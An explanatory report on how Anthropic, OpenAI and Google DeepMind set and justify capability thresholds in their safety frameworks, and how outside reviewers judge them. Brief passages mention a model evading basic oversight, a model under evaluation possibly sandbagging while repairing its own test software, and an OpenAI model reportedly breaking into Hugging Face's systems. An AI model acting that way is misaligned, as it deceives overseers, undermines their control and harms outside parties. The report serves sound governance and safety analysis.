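# How AI companies justify capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and how outsiders judge them

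## How do the three frameworks work, and why do the companies use thresholds?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company links what its models can do to the protections it will apply to them. For example, the company states in advance how it would find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and what it would have to do if so. Anthropic published the earliest of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish documents of this kind.

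The frameworks deal only with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers harms such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "severe" harm without giving a figure. The companies' other policies cover lesser harms.

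### The if-then commitment

Each framework centers on an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place before going on". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the general scheme in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, when it was still called ARC Evals. Under the proposal, a company says which abilities it could handle with its current protections and how it will look for signs that a model needs stronger ones. The company also promises to stop building more capable models if its protections lag behind. METR wanted a way to hold the company to these commitments, too.

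A company starts with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI system to cause harm and how. From this it derives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google, for instance, looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make that harm possible.

The companies then run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of a weapon-maker's work, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. A determined attacker would try to get round a model's refusals, so OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best tools available. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get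 more out of a model after its release. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the real threshold so that a model does not cross it unnoticed between rounds of testing.

A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. Some limit misuse, such as refusals by the model, filters that block dangerous answers, and account bans. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without the company's filters. A third kind guards against harmful actions by the model itself. Staff document the evidence that the safeguards work, and someone with authority decides whether to release the model. If the safeguards fall short, the company delays the release. At the most dangerous levels, it may also have to delay further training, since a thief or the model itself could do damage before any customer has access.

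A threshold commitment constrains a company because it requires the company to wait until adequate safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of this commitment in February 2026.

### One case in three frameworks

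The table shows how Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks treat a model that may help a novice make a biological weapon. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. "Uplift" is the extra help a person gets from the model. "AI Safety Level" (ASL) is Anthropic's name for a set of required safeguards, numbered by strictness.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
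| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Earlier versions | 1.0 (September 2023), 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (April 2026), 3.3 (May 2026) | First version (December 2023) | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) |
| Name of threshold | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | High, biological and chemical | Critical Capability Level (CCL): CBRN uplift level 1 |
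| Wording | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
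| Safeguards | ASL-3 protections: filters on dangerous content, controls on who gets exemptions, continual attempts to break the filters, security controls | Security controls to the High standard; misuse safeguards to the High standard before outside release | Security level 2+; misuse safeguards and a written safety case before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |

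OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

The three companies describe nearly the same danger but respond to it differently. OpenAI bars external release of a model at High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic now keeps two lists. One covers what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, including the ASL-3 protections. The other covers what it thinks every leading developer should do, which in this case is to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for novice weapon-makers but does not guarantee it. At Google, an unnamed company body decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable".

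At all three companies, insiders make the decisions. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or act without it, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall risk from the company's models. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

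That argument about rivals appears in every framework. OpenAI's has an escape clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a system without equivalent ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Google's version is looser. Its staff may count the weak safeguards on other public models as a reason why one more release adds little danger.

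### Steps above and below

OpenAI has two thresholds in each field it tracks, High and Critical. A High model amplifies existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model opens a route with no precedent. In biology, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish through connected equipment with no human involved. OpenAI must finish safeguards for a High model before release. It must have them in place for a Critical model during development, and under the framework's table of thresholds, staff must halt further development until the company has specified what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in September 2026. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, concerned cybersecurity, where the Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems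 and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

A model crosses Anthropic's higher biological threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a specialist to guide the design of a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Only a few hundred people in the world have that expertise. Anthropic responds by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends much more for the industry, including security that could probably keep out all but the strongest state attackers.

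Google, by contrast, added a tier below its CCLs in version 3.1 of its framework. The two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) mark abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. The CBRN TCL applies to the same low- and medium-resourced actors as the CBRN CCL, but to attacks with smaller consequences. The TCL for stealth and situational awareness applies to a model that understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

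A model at a TCL needs safeguards and an assessment of the risk that remains after them. Google does not require a safety case, the fuller written argument it requires at a CCL, and recommends no particular security level. For the stealth level, the assessment also covers risky uses inside the company, such as letting the model automate AI research, and staff repeat it periodically. The new tier lets Google respond before a model reaches the most serious level. It also makes the boundary between "significant" and "severe" more important, but Google defines neither word with a number.

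### What the companies hoped to gain

When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it described the four effects it had hoped for in 2023. Anthropic was loosening the policy at the time, so it had an interest in how it presented this history, but the account is unusually frank.

Anthropic wanted its thresholds to create pressure inside the company to build safeguards. If a launch depends on a safeguard, the people who want the launch have a reason to build it. Anthropic credits this pressure for the filters it developed to meet ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025. Outsiders can't check what it would have built otherwise, but the mechanism is plausible in a company with launch deadlines.

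Anthropic also wanted to start a race to the top, in which companies copy and outdo one another's protections. Both rivals had frameworks within eight months, but this is weak evidence of copying because the British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies in the autumn of 2023. OpenAI's footnotes are better evidence. In them, the company says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track.

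A third hope was that thresholds would help create agreement about risk. It would be publicly known when a model crossed one, and Anthropic could take its evidence to other companies and governments and ask them to act. Anthropic says this mostly failed because its test results were seldom clear. The last hope was that governments would be ready by the time the strictest safeguards were required. No single company can provide some of these safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that governments had acted slowly and that safety efforts had made little progress in Washington.

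OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives a more modest reason: the company wanted a guide for spotting progress in capabilities and then planning its response. Its framework also sets criteria for which dangers get a threshold. The danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, evaluators must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria. Google keeps a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory, so the same method does not lead every company to the same list.

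Strong security slows research, so Google tries to use only as much as the danger warrants. Its scale comes from RAND, an American research institute, and higher levels are meant to withstand stronger attackers. For a model that could help a novice make a weapon, Google recommends level 2 with additions against insiders and well-resourced criminals, because it reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, it recommends level 4. Google adds that its recommended levels will do society little good unless the whole field adopts them.

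Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest personal defence of thresholds at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He argued that developers can foresee that larger models will be more capable, but not which abilities will appear or when, so they need to test often and have a plan ready for what they find. He offered the RSP as a prototype for regulation and said that it was no substitute for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still defended the race to the top, with an example from hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice.

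Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appear to have said much less about thresholds as a design choice. OpenAI has given its reasons mostly in unsigned company posts. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, briefed reporters in August 2026, but the remarks Axios quoted were about urgency.

### Thresholds or a pause

These policies appeared during a debate over whether to stop developing more powerful AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Supporters of a pause suspected that if-then commitments were a way for companies to continue development.

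Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered them in October 2023 in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a general call for a pause leaves open what would end the pause, while an if-then commitment specifies which finding would stop the work and what would allow it to resume. That makes the commitment easier for a company to accept. He also thought governments could more easily write a practice into law if leading companies already followed it.

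Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, took a more reluctant position that month in *We're Not Ready*. He would have chosen a worldwide pause if he could, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would help, because developers who did not join could carry on. He thought if-then commitments were a good compromise between people who expected disaster soon and people who did not, but he saw a risk that politicians would mistake them for a complete solution.

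Both arguments depend on the tests detecting dangerous capabilities in time and on the company stopping when they do. In August 2026, OpenAI did pause one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes: the evidence that Astra might be Critical, and a security breach in which another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A threshold therefore contributed to the pause, but nobody can say whether it would have been enough without the breach.

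Anthropic's Amodei also now wants the industry to go more slowly, though he still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

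### How much risk is too much?

Siméon Campos, the founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, raised a different objection, about the order of the steps, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (October 2023). In established risk management, Campos argued, an organisation first states how much risk it will tolerate, as a likelihood and a severity, and then works out which conditions would exceed that level. Anthropic had started with capabilities and never said what chance of catastrophe it was prepared to accept. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high or a safeguard too weak, or check the company's claim to be responsible.

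In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly limit how much risk is acceptable. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They judged risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply, because estimates of risk from AI are so unreliable. To estimate the added chance of a biological attack, a company would have to guess how many people want to carry one out, how many of them fail for lack of knowledge, and how often a filter would stop them. With a capability threshold, an evaluator can at least test whether a model gives correct laboratory advice. They therefore recommended that companies set a tolerated level of risk, use it to help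 choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the tolerated level.

The companies have done part of this. OpenAI and Google both work backwards from a severe harm to the abilities that would make it possible, and OpenAI says how large the harm must be. Anthropic now promises to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. None of the three frameworks gives a probability. Instead of the number Campos wanted, they use the phrases "sufficiently minimize", "acceptable level" and "strong argument", and company insiders decide what those phrases require.

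## Can anyone tell when a model has crossed a threshold?

The thresholds leave as much to judgment as the safeguards do. A model crosses Anthropic's biology threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make a weapon. Suppose one such person in a thousand could succeed alone, and two in a thousand with the model. The chance has doubled but is still tiny, and Anthropic's policy gives no way to decide whether that is significant help. OpenAI also leaves open how much help counts as "meaningful" assistance, although it does specify the comparison, a novice with the tools of 2021. Google's threshold depends on added expected harm "at severe scale". To apply it, someone has to estimate how many more attacks a model would cause and how bad they would be, and then decide what counts as severe.

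Some fields allow more exact wording. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) single out one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model meets it if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. This wording leaves much less room for disagreement, though people could still differ on what counts as a generation.

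### Two outside assessments

Stelling did this work at SaferAI with its founder Campos and four other colleagues. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) and weighted the criteria by importance. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

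Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its misuse safeguards must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass a filter.

Low totals were likely from the start, because the criteria describe what mature industries do. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold set far too high. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The finding about missing numbers is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check it against the frameworks.

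In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of which practices OpenAI's framework guarantees. They borrowed a method from affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible or prevents. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, since only a demand leaves the company no way to avoid it. They also compared the framework's coverage with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT.

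Researchers found that the framework requests tests in three fields and gives testing low priority in 21 of the 24 categories, but requires no tests. The chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, controls the resources for its work, and can overrule it.

Part of this argument is too broad. Coggins and colleagues treat the framework's provisions as requests partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of nearly any company policy. Many of the 24 categories, such as unequal performance across social groups, lie outside a framework about mass casualties. Their point about the chief executive is stronger, because the person who wants to launch a model can also decide what "meaningful" means. The law may give the framework some force, since California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But a vague threshold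 is hard to violate, and Stelling and colleagues note that nobody has yet established what counts as a violation.

### The biology case

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first of its models to have them. Under the policy of the time, a model needed these protections if it had reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that it was far enough below. Anthropic had ruled out the need for them in its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. With Opus 4 it had not determined either way, and it kept the option of removing the protections if later tests put the model below the threshold. It called the step "precautionary and provisional", in a passage that Ho and Berg (2025) quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

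As long as models did worse than biologists on written questions about laboratory work, a company could argue that they were unlikely to make a novice dangerous. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That result removed the argument for safety, but it did not show that the model was dangerous, because a model can pass an exam and still fail to get a beginner through weeks of work with living cells. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity", and later gave it as one reason for rewriting its policy.

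Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. It did not name the trial, but the description fits one run by Active Site, a research non-profit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, helped pay for that trial, and the researchers thank Anthropic employees for their help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous content. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in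 building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

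The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the data, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

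Anthropic did not define "significant" help, so it is unclear whether 1.4 times qualifies. If the definition had been a tripling of a novice's success rate on such tasks, for example, the trial would have been fair evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short. If it had been a 20% increase, the same data would have leaned towards showing that they had crossed the threshold. A larger trial would narrow the range of likely effects, but whether the result counted as "significant" help would still depend on the definition.

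It is also unclear how well the laboratory study reflected real conditions. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so more practised users might have gained more. But the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a very different result from tests on a computer, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A company could cite either study, depending on whether it thought a lack of knowledge or a lack of manual skill held attackers back.

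The evidence also came late. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, the month in which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory, according to METR, whose account comes from one of the people who ran the trial. A team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year, whereas a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The same account includes a proposal to run such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests, and to build safeguards before the results are in. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

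WDBO, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic has since said Opus 4 was "well below" the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This does not show that the ASL-3 protections were unnecessary, because the threshold behind them concerned people with basic training rather than experts.

Few people are qualified to judge whether a model can replace an expert. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare specialists needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, found that this conclusion rested mostly on tests with human experts. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

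### The AI research case

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which its policy then defined as the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. According to the system card, the report that accompanied the model, Anthropic had set cutoff scores on short research tasks so that it could easily rule out any model that scored below them. Because Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the cutoffs, Anthropic relied instead on staff members' impressions of how the model handled long and complex work, and on a survey of 16 employees. According to the card, none of the 16 believed that the model could do the researcher's job.

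Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but conceded on its policy page that reaching this conclusion took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under time pressure, engineers had also used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could use such work to make itself look less capable, though Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case.

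METR examined the survey at Anthropic's invitation, with access to the questions. The most important one asked whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that an employee who saw a 40% chance and one who saw no chance would have ticked the same box. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide about ASL-4, the next level of safeguards.

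Five of the 16 employees had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the employees whose answers implied less risk. It reported that the five had misread the threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

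METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. The evidence from public use was not available on the day of release. METR was also not fully independent, since Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

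Anthropic made the uncertain judgment matter less by preparing for the possibility that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. A model over the threshold would have needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic wrote a report to that standard without settling whether it was required. It had done the same with Opus 4, applying the safeguards first and leaving the question open. This is a sensible response to doubt as long as the safeguards are not too burdensome.

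### Two years of progress in one

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published later that month, described the threshold for AI research differently. A model would reach it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the speed at which AI as a whole improves, although the new wording looks more exact because it includes a rate and a reference period.

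An example with invented numbers shows how much the two readings differ. Suppose that in a normal year half of all progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from having more computing power. If a model doubles what each researcher gets done, the researchers' contribution grows from 0.5 to 1 year's worth of progress while the contribution from computing power stays at 0.5, for a total of 1.5 years of progress in one year. The model has crossed the threshold if the phrase refers to productivity, but it is well short if the phrase refers to overall progress. To double overall progress, researchers would have to become three times as productive, raising their contribution to 1.5 years' worth.

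The gap matters for real models too. According to The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), the Opus 4.6 system card gives estimates of the model's productivity gain ranging from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. If the new wording had applied to Opus 4.6 and had meant productivity, the median estimate would have put the model exactly at the threshold. Such estimates may be badly off. METR doubts, based on its experience with trials of programmers, that people can judge how much AI speeds them up.

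In April 2026, Anthropic settled on overall progress in version 3.1, describing this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. The change removed an ambiguity, but overall progress is the harder quantity to observe. A company can ask its staff how much they get done. To measure overall progress, it has to compare a year of AI development with how that year would have gone without the model. METR suggests tracking indicators such as how efficiently new training methods use computing power. It also warns that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still choose the direction of that research. An acceleration threshold can catch that case even if a full-automation threshold misses it.

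### Does danger come in steps?

Some crossings are clear, as when OpenAI found that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a field where testers can watch a model find a flaw and exploit it. Most of the evidence elsewhere suggests that capabilities improve gradually. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to provide the safety buffer its first policy called for, a margin of sixfold growth in scale. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. In 2026 TIME magazine wrote that the red line Anthropic had expected had become a gradient. In an April 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), Google DeepMind assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that steady growth in computing power and research effort will not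 bring sudden large jumps in general capability.

Models can improve gradually overall and still surprise people in particular skills, and those surprises were what worried Amodei at Bletchley Park. A model can also become more useful without new training, for example through a better scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

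Harm can also rise faster than ability, because an attacker has to complete every stage of a project and modest gains at each stage multiply. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* uses this point to help explain why its result for all three core tasks together differed from its results for single tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice has a 40% chance of success at each of three independent stages. The chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If a model's help raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the chance of finishing more than triples, to about 22%.

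Thresholds are still useful if danger rises smoothly with capability, just as speed limits are useful though the danger of driving rises smoothly with speed. But no test can then show where to set the threshold. Someone has to decide how much danger is too much and act early enough to allow for error. Suppose a company cannot accept a model that gives novices a 10% chance of success. If its tests may be wrong by three percentage points, and the chance may rise by two more before the next round of testing, the company has to act when it measures 5%. Google's alert thresholds and Anthropic's sixfold buffer are margins of this kind. An outsider cannot tell whether either margin is wide enough without knowing the tolerated level of risk, which Campos asked for.

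A margin can also lead a company to add safeguards well before it needs them. In this example, a model that measures 5% might really be at 2%. Anthropic accepted that possibility with Opus 4, when the safeguards were filters and tighter security. If the same uncertain measurement required a company to halt training, the company would have a much stronger reason to dispute it.

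## Why have the companies rewritten their frameworks, and do outsiders accept the reasons?

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, said the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross one of the higher thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, that could have forced Anthropic to stop training. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement.

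### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Anthropic's old commitment to wait for adequate safeguards applied regardless of what other developers did, so it implied a promise to pause even if no one else did. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced that commitment with the two lists, and the company no longer commits to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic also dropped the escalating AI Safety Levels. It had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. It now considers a list of controls too rigid for future models and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. The name ASL-3 still refers to the protections already in place, which Anthropic promises to maintain or improve.

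The two lists differ most for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central logs of its critical development work, and systematic checks on its models' behaviour, but these measures don't guarantee that a foreign intelligence service couldn't steal the model.

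Anthropic added two kinds of public document, one of which is the Risk Report. Risk Reports cover its public models, and also models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it uses the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

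An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model over the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees nearly everything and can publish disagreements. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for Anthropic's safety work, and Anthropic grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will try not to lower them merely because it failed to reach them. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two goals by launching its exploratory security projects and finishing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These are modest tests of the Roadmap, since a company can launch a project without knowing whether it will work.

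Later versions changed less. Version 3.1 clarified the AI research threshold and made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the higher biology threshold. In version 3.0, a model had to "significantly help" a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The current test is whether a model can replace a rare specialist, which demands more ability, but it also covers weapons only about as destructive as COVID-19. Version 3.4 followed in July and kept the two lists.

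### How the escape clause grew

Anthropic's policy had always contained an exception. Version 1.0, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have had to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, covered much more ordinary circumstances. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. It would still have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

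Before version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic had to wait for adequate safeguards unless a rival's behaviour released it from the promise. Now it promises to delay a model over the AI research threshold in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In that second case, Anthropic must match their protections before going on.

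One careless competitor near the frontier is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises. Uncertainty about competitors is also enough, and a company can seldom see what its rivals are building or how well they protect it. Karnofsky acknowledged this difficulty. He expected the commitments to have little effect, good or bad, and saw them mainly as a statement of intentions.

### Earlier loosening

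SaferAI objected in October 2024 that version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced measurable thresholds with looser ones. The policy's change log supports much of this. Under version 1.0, Anthropic specified its tests in advance and the board approved them, whereas version 2.0 required staff to make a case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic also removed the sixfold safety buffer and a rule about how much computing power testers should spend drawing out a model's abilities, and it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six.

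Anthropic had practical reasons for rewriting its framework. A fixed test can miss a new danger or indicate danger too early, and the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Requiring an argument for safety also puts the burden of proof on the company, which in principle is stricter than waiting for a model to fail a test. But outsiders can no longer check a result against a standard set beforehand, so SaferAI's complaint about measurability stands even if the new tests are better.

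In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It said dangerous abilities do not emerge in clearly separated groups. As a result, Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months later with ASL-4 still largely undefined.

### Anthropic's defence

Karnofsky defended version 3.0 on the day it appeared. He thought the old commitment would have been a mistake even if Anthropic had been able to keep it, because less careful companies would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise told TIME that stopping would help nobody while competitors went ahead.

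Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of five. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to four. The pause would raise the total only if the other four became more than 25% riskier. Anthropic argues that this might happen because a company that stops loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence the rest of the industry. A lone pause also achieves less if the risks overlap, as when an attacker turned away by one company uses another company's model. Anthropic's case depends on how large these effects are, and it has not published an estimate.

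Karnofsky's second argument was that the old policy made it harder to assess risk honestly. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy could have severely damaged the company, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be good enough. He did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable decision, but he expected it to assess risk more honestly once an unwelcome finding no longer threatened such damage.

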